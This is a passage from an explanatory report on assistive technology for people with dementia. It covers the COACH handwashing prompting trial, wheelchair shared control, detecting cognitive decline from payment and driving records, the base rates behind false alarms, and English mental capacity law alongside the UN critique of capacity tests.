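| Short prompt | 11.6 | **8.9** | 6.8 |
| Detailed prompt | 9.8 | 8.5 | **7.4** |
| Call the caregiver | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The best choice changes from waiting to giving a short prompt, and then to giving a detailed one. If Arthur ignored the detailed prompt too, the system would lower its estimate of how responsive he is. Once neither prompt had more than a 40% chance of working, the best choice would be to call the caregiver.

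If the system had no penalty for prompting Arthur or calling the caregiver, it would call the caregiver every time, because the caregiver always succeeds. These penalties therefore protect Arthur's independence. Boger and her co-authors set their sizes by hand, drawing on earlier trials and brief conversations with caregivers. Hoey and colleagues acknowledge that designers should work them out carefully with caregivers and users.

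The real model has 207,360 possible states. A computer spent 42 hours working out the best actions in advance, so that COACH could look them up during a wash. Unlike the example, the model also plans more than one action ahead. Waiting can be worthwhile partly because the person's next movement may show whether they need help. In simulations by Boger and colleagues, a version that estimated responsiveness waited longer before repeating a prompt to someone slow to respond, while a version without this estimate repeated the prompt and risked annoying them.

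### The eight-week trial

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with six residents of a Toronto care home. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. For the first two weeks, a caregiver helped them as usual. For the next two, COACH gave the prompts while she waited outside, coming in only if the system called her or she saw a need. The team then repeated both phases.

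The table gives averages per wash. The test score is the average of two results on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking. In this study, a score below 10 counted as severe dementia and a score from 10 to 19 as moderate.

| Participant | Test score | Steps without human help (of 5), COACH off | COACH on | Contacts with caregiver, COACH off | COACH on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
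| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 15 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 13 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

When COACH was on, the five people with moderate dementia completed 11% more steps without human help and needed about 60% fewer contacts with the caregiver. Participants 4 and 5 account for more than 90% of that drop in contacts. Two others hardly needed help in the first place. Participant 8 usually skipped the soap and ignored COACH's reminders, sometimes telling it "No thank you, I don't want to", but she would use soap if the caregiver asked. This behavior is hard to reconcile with her perfect score for steps completed without human help.

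The test scores were a poor guide to who needed help. Participant 5 had the highest score but needed the most help of the five.

The prompts can explain only part of the improvement. Over about 100 washes with COACH, these five people completed roughly 46 more steps without human help than they would have at their earlier rate, but they completed a step in response to a correct prompt only 25 times. Some of the rest may be due to COACH waiting longer before stepping in. Mihailidis and colleagues noticed that people sometimes carried on after a pause that most caregivers would have interrupted. The caregiver was also outside, so she had fewer chances to give unnecessary help.

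COACH missed 18 of the 165 errors people made and gave 152 unnecessary prompts, slightly more than its 147 correct ones. Most of the unnecessary prompts told people to use soap, often after they had finished washing. The designers had made the system's estimate of a person's progress drift slowly from "finished" back to "not washed", in case it had wrongly concluded that the person was done. As a result, COACH told people who took a long time to dry their hands to start again.

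These false alarms irritated and confused people, and participant 6 told the system to "Shut up". When the system missed an error, people were less frustrated but usually couldn't finish without the caregiver.

### Spoken prompts and newer assistants

Later experiments tested what a prompt should contain. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* (Cannings, Brookman and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts on tablets that people used at home. In the first experiment, 11 people with dementia received prompts for five simple actions, such as drinking water or putting on something warm. Each prompt combined text, an icon or a photograph with silence, a symbolic sound or a spoken instruction. Spoken instructions worked better than sounds or pictures.

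In a second experiment, the researchers divided longer tasks into one, three or seven prompts. Smaller steps generally helped people do more on their own, though the best number of prompts varied by person. In the third, frequent reminders kept people working on a task for longer, but many still needed a care partner to get them started. A care partner judged whether each prompt in the first experiment was useful, and was often there to help, so the results may not apply to someone who lives alone.

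Newer assistants could make spoken help more flexible. Dove, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe a voice assistant in *Co‐creating CUE‐D* that uses large language models to give cues suited to the individual user. They are recruiting 20 people with dementia and their family carers to try it on tasks such as setting a reminder. The researchers are using these sessions to find usability problems, not to measure whether the assistant helps people wash or dress.

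Speech recognition may be an obstacle. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (2026), a review, describes a robot that Akinrintoyo and Salomons tested in 2025 with five people with dementia. The participants enjoyed using the robot and were willing to continue, but it often failed to understand what they said.

Larger studies of robots have mostly measured other outcomes. In *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, Lim and Oh (2025) studied 66 people at two day-care centres. Those in a six-week robot programme gained 3.9 points on a cognitive test, while the comparison group hardly changed. In *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed randomized trials that measured quality of life and behavioural symptoms such as agitation. Neither study shows whether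 a robot can guide someone through a daily task.

### Who should steer the wheelchair

A prompting system leaves the person to do the task, whereas a powered wheelchair can share the driving or do all of it. Care homes often refuse powered wheelchairs to residents with cognitive impairment, because the residents might hurt themselves or someone else. Those who can't walk far or push a manual chair then have to wait for staff to move them.

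In *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016) asked ten care-home residents to try three kinds of help. The residents were 62 to 98 years old and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. A hidden operator imitated an intelligent wheelchair by overriding the resident's joystick when necessary. Mitchell (2014), one of the researchers, describes software that blended the signals from the resident's and operator's joysticks.

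- **Stopping:** the chair slowed down within 60 cm of an obstacle and stopped within 30 cm, leaving the resident to find a way round.
- **Steering correction:** the chair turned away from an obstacle within 30 cm, usually without slowing down.
- **Automatic driving:** the chair drove itself, but the resident could stop it.

Each resident tried all three kinds of help three times on each of five tasks, such as entering an elevator or parking at a table. After each task they ranked the three kinds, giving 50 rankings in total. Residents ranked steering correction above stopping in 56% of the rankings and below it in 18%, with no clear preference in the rest. They ranked it above automatic driving in 52% and below it in 34%. Both differences were statistically significant. They ranked automatic driving above stopping slightly more often than below it, but that difference could be due to chance.

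Steering correction seems to have appealed to residents because it kept them moving while leaving them in charge. One man complained that when the chair stopped, he had to find free space by "trial and error". Automatic driving made some residents anxious, and one woman wanted the chair to follow her wishes "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as nobody got hurt. Another resident would happily have used automatic driving all day.

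Several people wanted different help at different times. A man with Parkinson's disease would choose automatic driving when his symptoms made it hard to move, but otherwise wanted to drive himself. He also found steering correction frustrating when he thought he could park without it. He suggested starting with basic safety features, then training the driver, and only then having the chair compensate for what the driver couldn't do. A woman who often fell asleep during automatic driving worried that she would "forget how to drive" if she always used it.

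The hidden operator drove almost perfectly, so residents might trust a real automatic wheelchair less. The study measured preferences over a few weeks, not whether anyone's driving got better or worse. But it suggests that a person's diagnosis is not enough to choose their level of assistance, because the same person may want more help in a crowded hallway or on a bad day.

### Following a person through decline

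None of these studies adjusted help over months of decline. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* (2025), a review, mentions one small group who kept their gains from audio prompts for six months. The systems behind those and related results were simple. A light beam detected when someone reached for an object, and a Walkman played the next instruction. It may also be hard to keep people interested. Pappadà, Chattat and colleagues (2021), in *Assistive Technologies in Dementia Care*, cite a review in which people rated technology for daily living well but used it less over time.

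One participant in the COACH trial seemed to decline. Participant 1, who had severe dementia, completed a step after 5 of 33 correct prompts in her first two weeks with COACH, but after none of 40 in the second two weeks. Her average contacts with the caregiver rose from 10.6 to 20.6 per wash. The change in how she responded to prompts was more informative than her test score, which fell only from 5 to 3, a small change given that participant 3's rose from 12 to 18 over the same eight weeks.

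COACH's long-term estimate could not have recorded this decline. Hoey and colleagues calculated it from the logs after the trial and found a probability of more than 99.9% that participant 1 was already at the lowest of the three levels. For someone at a higher level, the system would be slow to detect a decline because it assumes that the level never changes. Knowledge tracing without forgetting has the same problem. A designer could add more levels and a small chance of moving between them each month. Hoey and colleagues recognise that their system has only "limited adaptivity" and that progressive dementia requires more.

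Participant 1 also shows that a person who needs more help may not benefit from more prompts. Someone who no longer responds to spoken instructions may need another person to demonstrate the step or guide their hands. An assistant that can only talk should at some point stop repeating itself and call someone to help.

Withdrawing help can still be right when someone with cognitive impairment is learning something new. Smith, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the feasibility of an error-minimized approach to powered wheelchair skills*, taught 25 older adults with cognitive impairment to drive a powered wheelchair. In one version of the training, a trainer could override the wheelchair by remote control. According to the trial's registration, as copied on the website Syfrah, the trainer would reduce this input until the learner could manage alone. All the participants, including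 those who had ordinary training, learned the necessary skills with only minor errors, some in as few as six sessions. The trial therefore doesn't show that gradually reducing the trainer's input was responsible.

The COACH trial tested how people who already knew the task did when the prompts stopped. When COACH was turned off after its first two weeks, participant 4 dropped from an average of 5.0 steps without human help to 4.5, and participant 5 from 4.1 to 3.8. Both recovered when it was turned back on. Mihailidis and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from using the device and not from learning. But both participants did better during the break than before they first used COACH, when they averaged 3.6 and 3.3 steps, so they may have learned something or got used to the room. The caregiver was there to help during the break, and the results might have been worse without her.

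A schedule that steadily removes prompts would therefore probably cause failures without restoring much skill. But too much help also does harm. *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* (2025) describes "excess disability", which occurs when people with dementia function worse than they could because others underestimate them and give them too few chances to act. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest introducing COACH early, partly because it did no apparent harm to the two most capable participants. Those two used it for only four weeks, which is too short to rule out harm from years of prompting.

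A better approach is to wait a few seconds at every step before prompting, which gives the person a chance to act but still offers help before they get stuck. Each pause also tests whether they can do the step unaided. If someone who used to reach for the towel unprompted in nine washes out of ten now does so in five, that may be an early sign of decline, although a new towel rail or an infection could also be the cause.

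Ellen's assistant could likewise remind her about a bill before paying it for her. If she stopped responding to the reminders, it could ask whether she would like her daughter to go through the bills with her.

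## Detecting decline from driving, typing and payments

COACH used a camera to follow every step of one task. Phones, cars and banks record less detail about each task but cover far more of a person's life, often for years before anyone suspects dementia. Researchers have searched these records for early signs of cognitive decline. Such signs could help an assistant like Ellen's decide when to do more.

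People easily confuse three claims that such records can support: that people who later develop dementia miss more payments, on average, than people who don't; that Ellen probably has early dementia; and that Ellen can no longer pay her bills. We may learn little about Ellen from a real difference between groups, and she could have early dementia and still pay every bill on time.

### Missed payments before a diagnosis

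*The Financial Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2020) linked the credit reports of 81,364 older Americans who lived alone to their records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of those who developed dementia had a payment at least 30 days late, compared with 7.3% of similar people who did not develop it. Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9% and 6.9%.

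Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, studied 2.4 million people, about 477,000 of whom were diagnosed with dementia. From a baseline of 7.6%, the chance of a late payment rose by 0.5 percentage points five years before diagnosis, 1.0 point two years before and 1.5 to 2.2 points in the final year. For people living alone, these effects were two to three times as large as in the earlier study, possibly because Gresenz and colleagues matched records by Social Security number instead of by address and date of birth. They found no such rise before a diagnosis of cancer, hip fracture or arthritis, so poor health in general is an unlikely explanation.

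Both studies used diagnoses from insurance claims. Gresenz and colleagues cite an estimate that claims correctly classify 85% of people with dementia and 89% of people without it. Some people in the comparison groups therefore probably had dementia, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one.

Even so, a late payment is weak evidence about one person. About 90% of people had no late payment in the last quarter before their diagnosis, and late payments were only about 1.3 times as common as at baseline. If Ellen had a 5% chance of early dementia before she missed a payment, the missed payment would raise it to about 6%. Neither study tried to predict who would become ill. Gresenz is working on that with a team that includes a neurologist and a computer scientist, but according to Georgetown University, they still hope to develop a working algorithm.

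Bank records contain much more than late payments. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared 16,742 customers of a British bank who had lost the ability to manage their money with 50,226 similar customers. The person each customer had earlier appointed to take over their finances reported this loss when registering with the bank, so the evidence was that report rather than a medical diagnosis.

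In the five years before registration, the share of customers who paid for a hotel was 9.6 percentage points lower in the group that lost capacity, and the share who bought clothes was 9.1 points lower. Spending on everyday activities began to fall about nine years before registration, but lost cards, forgotten PINs and other errors became more common only about two years before. These errors also stayed rare. The group asked for 0.002 more PIN resets per person per month, or about one extra request per person every 40 years. A difference that small can be statistically convincing across 67,000 people but is too small to help judge any one of them.

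### Driving records

Driving demands memory, attention and judgement, and a small device plugged into the car can record every trip. The largest US study of this kind, LongROAD, followed drivers who were 65 to 79 when they joined. Di, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Naturalistic Driving Data to Predict Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia*, trained a model on its records. Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline that doesn't yet stop a person from living independently. Chen, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Early Detours*, looked for it in another group of drivers. Bayat, Babulal and colleagues (2021), in *GPS driving*, looked for an even earlier stage, preclinical Alzheimer's disease, when the brain has begun to change but the person has no symptoms.

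The table gives each model's AUC, a common measure of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen affected case higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Study | Drivers | Reference diagnosis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues | 2,977, of whom 64 were affected | Mild cognitive impairment or dementia, from medical records and yearly interviews | 0.90 (driving, age, sex, race and education) |
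| Bayat and colleagues | 139, of whom 64 were affected | Preclinical Alzheimer's disease, from spinal fluid | 0.82 (driving alone) |
| Chen and colleagues | 321, of whom 56 were affected | Mild cognitive impairment, from a clinical assessment and cognitive tests | 0.82 (driving alone) |

These figures probably overstate how well the models would work on new people. Di's and Bayat's teams treated each month of driving as a separate case, so the same driver could appear in both the training and test data. Al-Hindawi, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Leveraging Naturalistic Driving Digital Biomarkers for Early Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection* that this can inflate accuracy. If a woman with dementia drives to the same church and shop every week, a model can learn her routine and classify her other months correctly without having learned anything about dementia. Adding age to Bayat's model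 raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.94, perhaps partly because age also helps to identify individual drivers. An earlier, simpler analysis by Babulal (2019), *Naturalistic Driving Behavior as a Neurobehavioral Marker of Preclinical Alzheimer’s Disease*, reported an AUC of only 0.73.

The newer evidence has other limits. epocrates' *Daily driving patterns may signal early cognitive decline in older adults* (2025) notes that Chen's team had not tested its results on an outside group. Al-Hindawi's model was 78% accurate, but the study had usable data from only 19 people, most of whom drove for about a week. Healthy drivers made about 79% of the recorded trips, so a model that labeled every trip healthy could have been right about as often.

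One study, *Identifying major depressive disorder in older adults through naturalistic driving behaviors* (Chen, Brown and colleagues, 2025), did keep each driver's months entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Its model achieved an AUC of 0.84 on drivers outside the training data. But the model was detecting depression, and everyone in the study was cognitively normal.

Even a model that detected dementia perfectly would not show who can drive. *In-vehicle sensors to detect changes in cognition of older drivers* reports that 67% of drivers with dementia fail road tests, compared with 3% of other drivers, so a third of those with dementia pass. *Sensor-Detected Differences in Behaviors of Older Drivers* describes an Australian study in which people with mild cognitive impairment had some extra trouble with junctions and parking, but not enough for the researchers to recommend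 restrictions. A road test is therefore a much better basis for deciding whether someone should drive than a prediction from their trips.

### Typing and conversation

A phone can record how quickly someone types, how long they pause between keys and how often they correct themselves. The review *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a study by Lam and colleagues, who followed 102 people with the disease and 24 healthy people for two weeks. Their typing correlated weakly to moderately with standard tests of thinking and hand movement. The review concludes that there is still little evidence on how to monitor thinking reliably in this way.

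Typing also reflects many things besides dementia, so slow typing could have any of several causes. *Keying Into Cognition* found that typing could help estimate mental speed in people with mood disorders, and that the times of day when people typed contained information about their sleep. *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability* lists earlier attempts to use typing to detect mild cognitive impairment, multiple sclerosis, bipolar disorder and loneliness.

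The evidence on conversation is older. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Early signs of dementia in driving, credit scores* reports that Japanese researchers trained a model on the pitch, loudness and silences in recorded interviews, and it could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. This is easier than spotting the first changes in someone who still seems well. An assistant could also time Ellen on familiar tasks, such as checking a bill, but it would have to allow for interruptions and unusually hard bills.

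### What a flag means for one person

Even an accurate model will mostly flag healthy people if few of the people it monitors are ill. Suppose a bank monitors 2,000 customers, of whom 100 (5%) have early dementia. Its model flags 85 of those 100 (a sensitivity of 85%), but it also flags 190 of the 1,900 who don't have dementia (a specificity of 90%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
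| Early dementia | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| No dementia | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 275 | 1,725 | 2,000 |

Only 85 of the 275 people flagged, or 31%, have dementia. If 1% of the customers had it, the figure would be 8%.

In the LongROAD data, the model that used age and driving found 74% of the months from impaired drivers, and 89% of the months it flagged were from impaired drivers. But Di and colleagues had deliberately tested it on more impaired months than healthy ones, 102 against 77. In the full data, only 1.2% of months came from impaired drivers, so with the same error rates, about 7% of the flagged months would be correct.

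Repeated testing creates more false alarms. If the bank ran its model every month and the errors were independent, the model would falsely flag 72% of healthy customers at least once within a year. In practice the errors would tend to fall on the same people, such as those with unusual habits, so the model would falsely flag fewer customers but flag some of them many times.

A flag like this can't justify automatically taking something away from the person. If the bank froze every flagged account, it would lock out 190 healthy people to protect 85 who were ill, and many of the 85 could probably still manage their money. The same objection applies to taking over Ellen's bills, telling her family that she has dementia or reporting her to the authority that licenses drivers. A flag could justify a small step that she can easily refuse, such as asking whether she has had trouble with her bills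 lately.

It could also justify a second test. A different test with the same accuracy and independent errors would flag about 72 of the 85 flagged people with dementia and 19 of the 190 flagged people without it, so 79% of the people flagged twice would have dementia. Another month of the same bank records would add much less, because whatever caused the first false alarm might still be there. The first test missed 15 people with dementia, so the absence of a flag doesn't rule it out.

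### Comparing people with their own past

Healthy people differ so much that a comparison with the average can miss a large personal change. In Bayat's study, drivers without preclinical Alzheimer's disease made 114 trips a month on average, with a standard deviation of 40, and those with it made 103. If Ellen used to make 150 trips a month and now makes 110, she has cut her trips by more than a quarter but still looks like an average healthy driver. *Characterizing Navigational Changes in Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease* (Long, Babulal and Bayat, 2025) found a statistically significant relationship between the disease, age and the complexity of people's routes, but it explained only 8% of the variation between drivers.

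Chen's study of mild cognitive impairment directly supports comparing people with their own past. The impaired and unimpaired groups drove similarly at the start, then diverged over 40 months as the impaired drivers made fewer trips and stayed closer to home. Gresenz and colleagues' study of late payments also relied on changes within each person, which removed the effect of lasting differences between people, such as some always having been careless with bills.

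If an assistant compares each month with the previous three, it may never detect a slow decline, because the baseline declines too. It would do better to compare each month with a fixed record from when Ellen was well and add up the small departures, as the CUSUM chart does for doctors. But healthy people also drive less as they age, so the assistant would still need to account for how much change is normal at her age.

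### How help removes the evidence

The help that masked Ellen's decline in her bill records would also keep these models from detecting it. Because a healthy spouse might take over the finances and hide the problem, Nicholas and colleagues studied people who lived alone. Automatic payment can hide it too. Gresenz and colleagues found that trouble with credit cards began about six years before diagnosis but trouble with mortgages only about three years before, and they note that people are more likely to pay mortgages automatically. Once payments are automatic, the first visible sign may be that the person doesn't update the payment details after the bank replaces a card.

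Assistance can hide signs of decline. In Whittaker (2026), *Could Your Bank Account Reveal Dementia Before Diagnosis?*, Nicholas recommends automatic bill payment as protection against future decline. This is sensible, but it removes the late payments that she identified as an early sign in her own research. Autocorrect hides typing errors, and a car that brakes early for its driver reduces the hard braking that helped Di's model.

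Designers can avoid much of this loss by recording what the person did before the system helped, as in the unassisted check on Ellen's bills. A keyboard could count the corrections it made, and a car could log how often it had to brake for the driver. Some of the changes in the British bank data, such as fewer hotel stays, would still be visible if payments were automatic, but they have many explanations other than decline.

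### Other causes of the same signal

Depression is particularly likely to be confused with dementia. Chen, Brown and colleagues point out that depression can cause memory trouble, poor concentration and slow thinking, and that early Alzheimer's disease can cause apathy that looks like depression. They compared drivers with and without depression, so their model doesn't show whether driving records can distinguish depression from dementia. The table lists depression and other causes an assistant would need to consider.

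| Possible cause | What might change | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Slower typing, missed bills, different driving | A mood questionnaire and a doctor's assessment, then a repeat test after treatment |
| Medication | Slower reactions, drowsiness, less driving | Compare the date of the change with new prescriptions, and ask a doctor or pharmacist to review them |
| Poor sleep | More errors on some days than others | Ask about sleep, and repeat the test after several good nights |
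| Poor eyesight | Typing errors, unread bills, less night driving | An eye test |
| New device | Slower typing from one particular day | Check the date, then allow a few weeks to adjust or test on the old device |
| Lack of practice | Errors mainly in tasks the assistant has taken over | A period of supported practice, then an unassisted check |
| Change in circumstances | Fewer trips after retirement, late bills when money is short | Ask the person |

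Timing can help separate these causes. A sudden change on the day Ellen gets a new phone probably comes from the phone. A sudden change with no such explanation could come from a stroke or an infection, in which case she needs medical help quickly. More than one cause may be present, so finding that Ellen sleeps badly would not rule out dementia.

### Trusted contacts and temporary holds

American brokerage firms already have rules for acting on a suspicion they can't prove. Rule 4512 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms, requires them to ask customers with personal accounts whether they want to name a trusted contact. Long and Mierswa explain in a comment on the rules that the firm can approach this person with concerns about the customer, including possible fraud. The role does not give the contact control of the account.

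Rule 2165 allows a stronger response. According to JD Supra's *Updated FINRA Guidance Concerning the Protection of Senior Investors*, a firm can temporarily stop money or securities from leaving the account of a customer aged 65 or over if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the customer. Signs of cognitive decline alone would not meet that test. The hold can last up to 55 business days, or 11 weeks. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) proposes raising the limit to 145 business days, nearly seven months, and letting firms call the trusted contact an "emergency contact". FINRA (2026) has since filed proposed amendments with the Securities and Exchange Commission, along with a proposed new rule allowing temporary delays for suspected fraud against any customer.

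The available figures show how many people have a trusted contact, but not how much the contacts help. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* reports that 42% of investors had named one in 2024, up from 38% in 2021. Nearly half of the rest said they would name one if asked, although firms have had to ask since 2018. Many customers may have overlooked the question among the other paperwork.

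The American Securities Association, an industry group, supports short holds but warns that long ones could lock older people out of their accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026). A person who needs the money for rent or care could suffer more from a mistaken hold than from the fraud it was meant to prevent.

An assistant could copy the gradual approach. It might first ask Ellen about an unusual payment, then contact her daughter if Ellen had named her for this purpose, and briefly delay the payment only if there were specific signs of fraud. It would leave her other payments alone. None of these steps requires the assistant to decide whether Ellen has dementia or has lost mental capacity.

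### Who should learn of the result

Early warning could protect money that people will later need for care. Nicholas and colleagues estimate that penalties and extra interest on late payments would cost the households in their study between $383 and $670 in the four years before diagnosis. Bad investments and scams can cost much more. Late payments eventually become less common after diagnosis, and Gresenz and colleagues think this may be because relatives start to help. But in Kung and Ankuda (2025), *Predictors of Receiving Help with Banking Among Older Adults With Probable Dementia*, only 53% of people with probable dementia had received help with banking in the previous month.

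The privacy objection is that people gave these records to a bank, a phone company or a car maker for other reasons. When the British customers opened their accounts, they agreed through a privacy notice that the bank could use their anonymised data for research, which is very different from letting it estimate whether they personally have dementia. A lender with such an estimate could cut their credit, and an insurer could raise their premiums. Comparing people with their own past makes the problem worse because it requires years of detailed records. A supporter of early warning quoted by Physician's Weekly accepts that people would have "to surrender some privacy and to trust a system to care for us".

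Supporters disagree about who should receive the warning. Medical Xpress' *Banking behavior could be used to detect early Alzheimer's, finds new research* (2024) describes a proposal for banks to tell a trusted person nominated by the customer. A researcher interviewed in I.M. Matters' *Finances can offer clues to cognitive problems* (2022) also thinks banks are best placed to notice a change, but says someone would still have to arrange a medical evaluation. Telling relatives is risky because some exploit older people. Nicholas warns families not to give anyone unrestricted access to an account.

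The assistant should normally tell Ellen first, and describe what it observed instead of offering a diagnosis. It could mention that she has needed a second reminder for four bills this spring, which is unusual for her, and suggest that she talk to her doctor if she has noticed other changes. She could then decide whether to share the records. But according to Nicholas, people in early decline often become overconfident about their finances, so Ellen might dismiss the message. The assistant could then turn to a contact she chose while she was well, provided she had also agreed what it could tell them.

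## The law of mental capacity and when a helper may step in

A trusted contact can talk to Ellen about a payment but has no power to stop it. In many countries, whether anyone may overrule her depends on her mental capacity. England and Wales have a detailed test for this, which courts have applied to decisions ranging from hoarding to marriage. A United Nations committee says that failing such a test does not justify taking decisions away from people.

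### The test in England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out five principles for anyone who may have to decide for someone else:

1. Assume that a person has capacity unless the evidence establishes otherwise.
2. Take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that they can't.
3. Do not treat a person as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise.
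4. Act in the best interests of a person who lacks capacity.
5. Before acting, consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make a decision. They count as unable if they fail at even one of four things: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, and communicating a choice. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, understanding an explanation in simple language or pictures is sufficient, and a person who retains the information only briefly can still have capacity. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding.

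The impairment can be temporary, and a person's age or diagnosis alone never shows a lack of capacity. The impairment also has to be the reason the person can't decide. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the Supreme Court told assessors to ask first whether the person can make the decision, and only then whether an impairment explains why not. If Ellen can't follow a pension statement because it is badly written, she doesn't lack capacity.

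The test applies to one decision at one time. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection considers correct legal test* describes an expert who had to report separately on eight decisions by the same woman, including where she lived, whom she saw, whether she married and how she managed her money. Capacity can also return. In a case in 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2025), a doctor concluded that a man could manage his finances, and acknowledged that earlier assessors might have concluded otherwise. The Irish Times' *Widow had capacity to make will despite 'dementia' statement on death cert* (2026) reports a similar Irish case, in which a judge accepted a woman's 2022 will even though her death certificate mentioned dementia.

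An assistant therefore shouldn't have a single setting for "lacks capacity". Ellen might be unable to judge an investment in the evening but able to the next morning, and she might be able to choose a charity at either time.

### Two rulings in 2026

The wording of the test has not changed, but two recent rulings affect how to apply it. One concerns the assumption that everyone has capacity. A council had assessed a man's care needs without assessing his capacity, and a judge ruled that the assumption entitled it to do so. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal disagreed. If there is reason to doubt a person's capacity, a qualified professional must assess it before the council completes its assessment of needs.

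The other ruling concerns people who lack capacity to decide where they live. Under a 2014 judgment, such people counted as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and not free to leave, even if content. This gave them a right to legal safeguards. The court has now overruled that judgment, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). A person without mental capacity may be able to give "valid consent" to confinement if they have a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can show whether they are happy with them. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about what the person feels.

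This lower standard doesn't extend to gifts or payments. CQC (2026), the regulator of care services in England, says it doesn't even cover consent to care and treatment. The government's guidance on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns staff that compliance does not automatically mean consent, and tells them to watch for fear, pressure and a wish not to be a burden. The warning also applies to assistants, because a user who never objects to what an assistant does may agree with it or may have given up trying to follow it.

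The ruling gives more weight to what people with impaired capacity say they want, yet three disability charities said it "sets us back decades", according to a UK Parliament document. They fear that people who seem content may no longer get the independent checks that could reveal a problem.

### How clinicians assess the four abilities

Clinicians often assess capacity using a similar set of abilities, which the American researchers Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum developed for decisions about medical treatment. A hypothetical case shows how they might apply to money. George, who is 74 and has early Alzheimer's disease, tells his assistant to send £20,000 of his £60,000 savings to Diane, whom he met online six weeks ago.

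| Ability | Closest part of the English test | Question for George | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Understand and retain | What happens to the money if you send it? | He thinks it will stay in his account |
| Appreciation | Use or weigh | Could this go wrong for you? | He knows about online fraud but can't consider that it might apply to Diane |
| Reasoning | Use or weigh | Why £20,000 and not less? | He can't compare the gift with any alternative |
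| Expressing a choice | Communicate | What do you want to do? | He gives a different answer each time |

Appreciation means seeing that the facts apply to oneself. The English test doesn't list it separately, although Northern Ireland's does. Grisso and Appelbaum also developed the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a structured interview that takes about 20 minutes. It gives a score for each ability but has no pass mark, because the clinician must still judge whether the person can make the particular decision.

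Assessors can agree well on whether someone has mental capacity. Cairns and colleagues (2005) had two interviewers assess 55 psychiatric inpatients on different days, using the MacArthur interview to guide their judgement. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Capacity seems harder to judge in people with early dementia. Marson and colleagues (1997) showed five doctors videos of 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people discussing a medical decision. The doctors' agreement about capacity was 98% for the healthy people but only 56% for the patients (a kappa of 0.14, little better than chance). In a later study by Marson's team, doctors who applied specific legal standards reached 76% agreement about patients.

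Competent assessors may therefore well disagree about a case like George's. Software that learned from one doctor's past assessments would reproduce that doctor's standard, and its consistency could make the result look more certain than it is.

### The case against capacity tests

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people "legal capacity on an equal basis with others". Legal capacity includes the power to make decisions that the law recognises, such as signing a contract or giving money away. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention says poor decision-making skills, even if real, never justify taking this power away.

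The committee makes two objections to tests like the English one. First, they discriminate, because many people give money to a new partner without weighing the consequences, but only those with an impairment risk losing the right to do so. Second, the tests assume that an assessor can accurately judge how another person's mind works, and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails. Marson's first study gives some support to this second objection.

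The committee wants states to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making, which helps people reach and express their own decisions. Supporters should follow a person's will and preferences instead of an outsider's view of their best interests. If nobody can determine that person's will and preferences after serious efforts, supporters should act on the best interpretation of what the person would want.

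One reply is that a person's will can be unclear or contradictory. George may want both to help Diane and to be able to afford care at home. Someone then has to choose between these wishes, and an informal supporter's choice may get less scrutiny than a court would impose. *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (Freeman et al., 2015) also argues that the committee's approach could leave people with severe mental illness without treatment they need.

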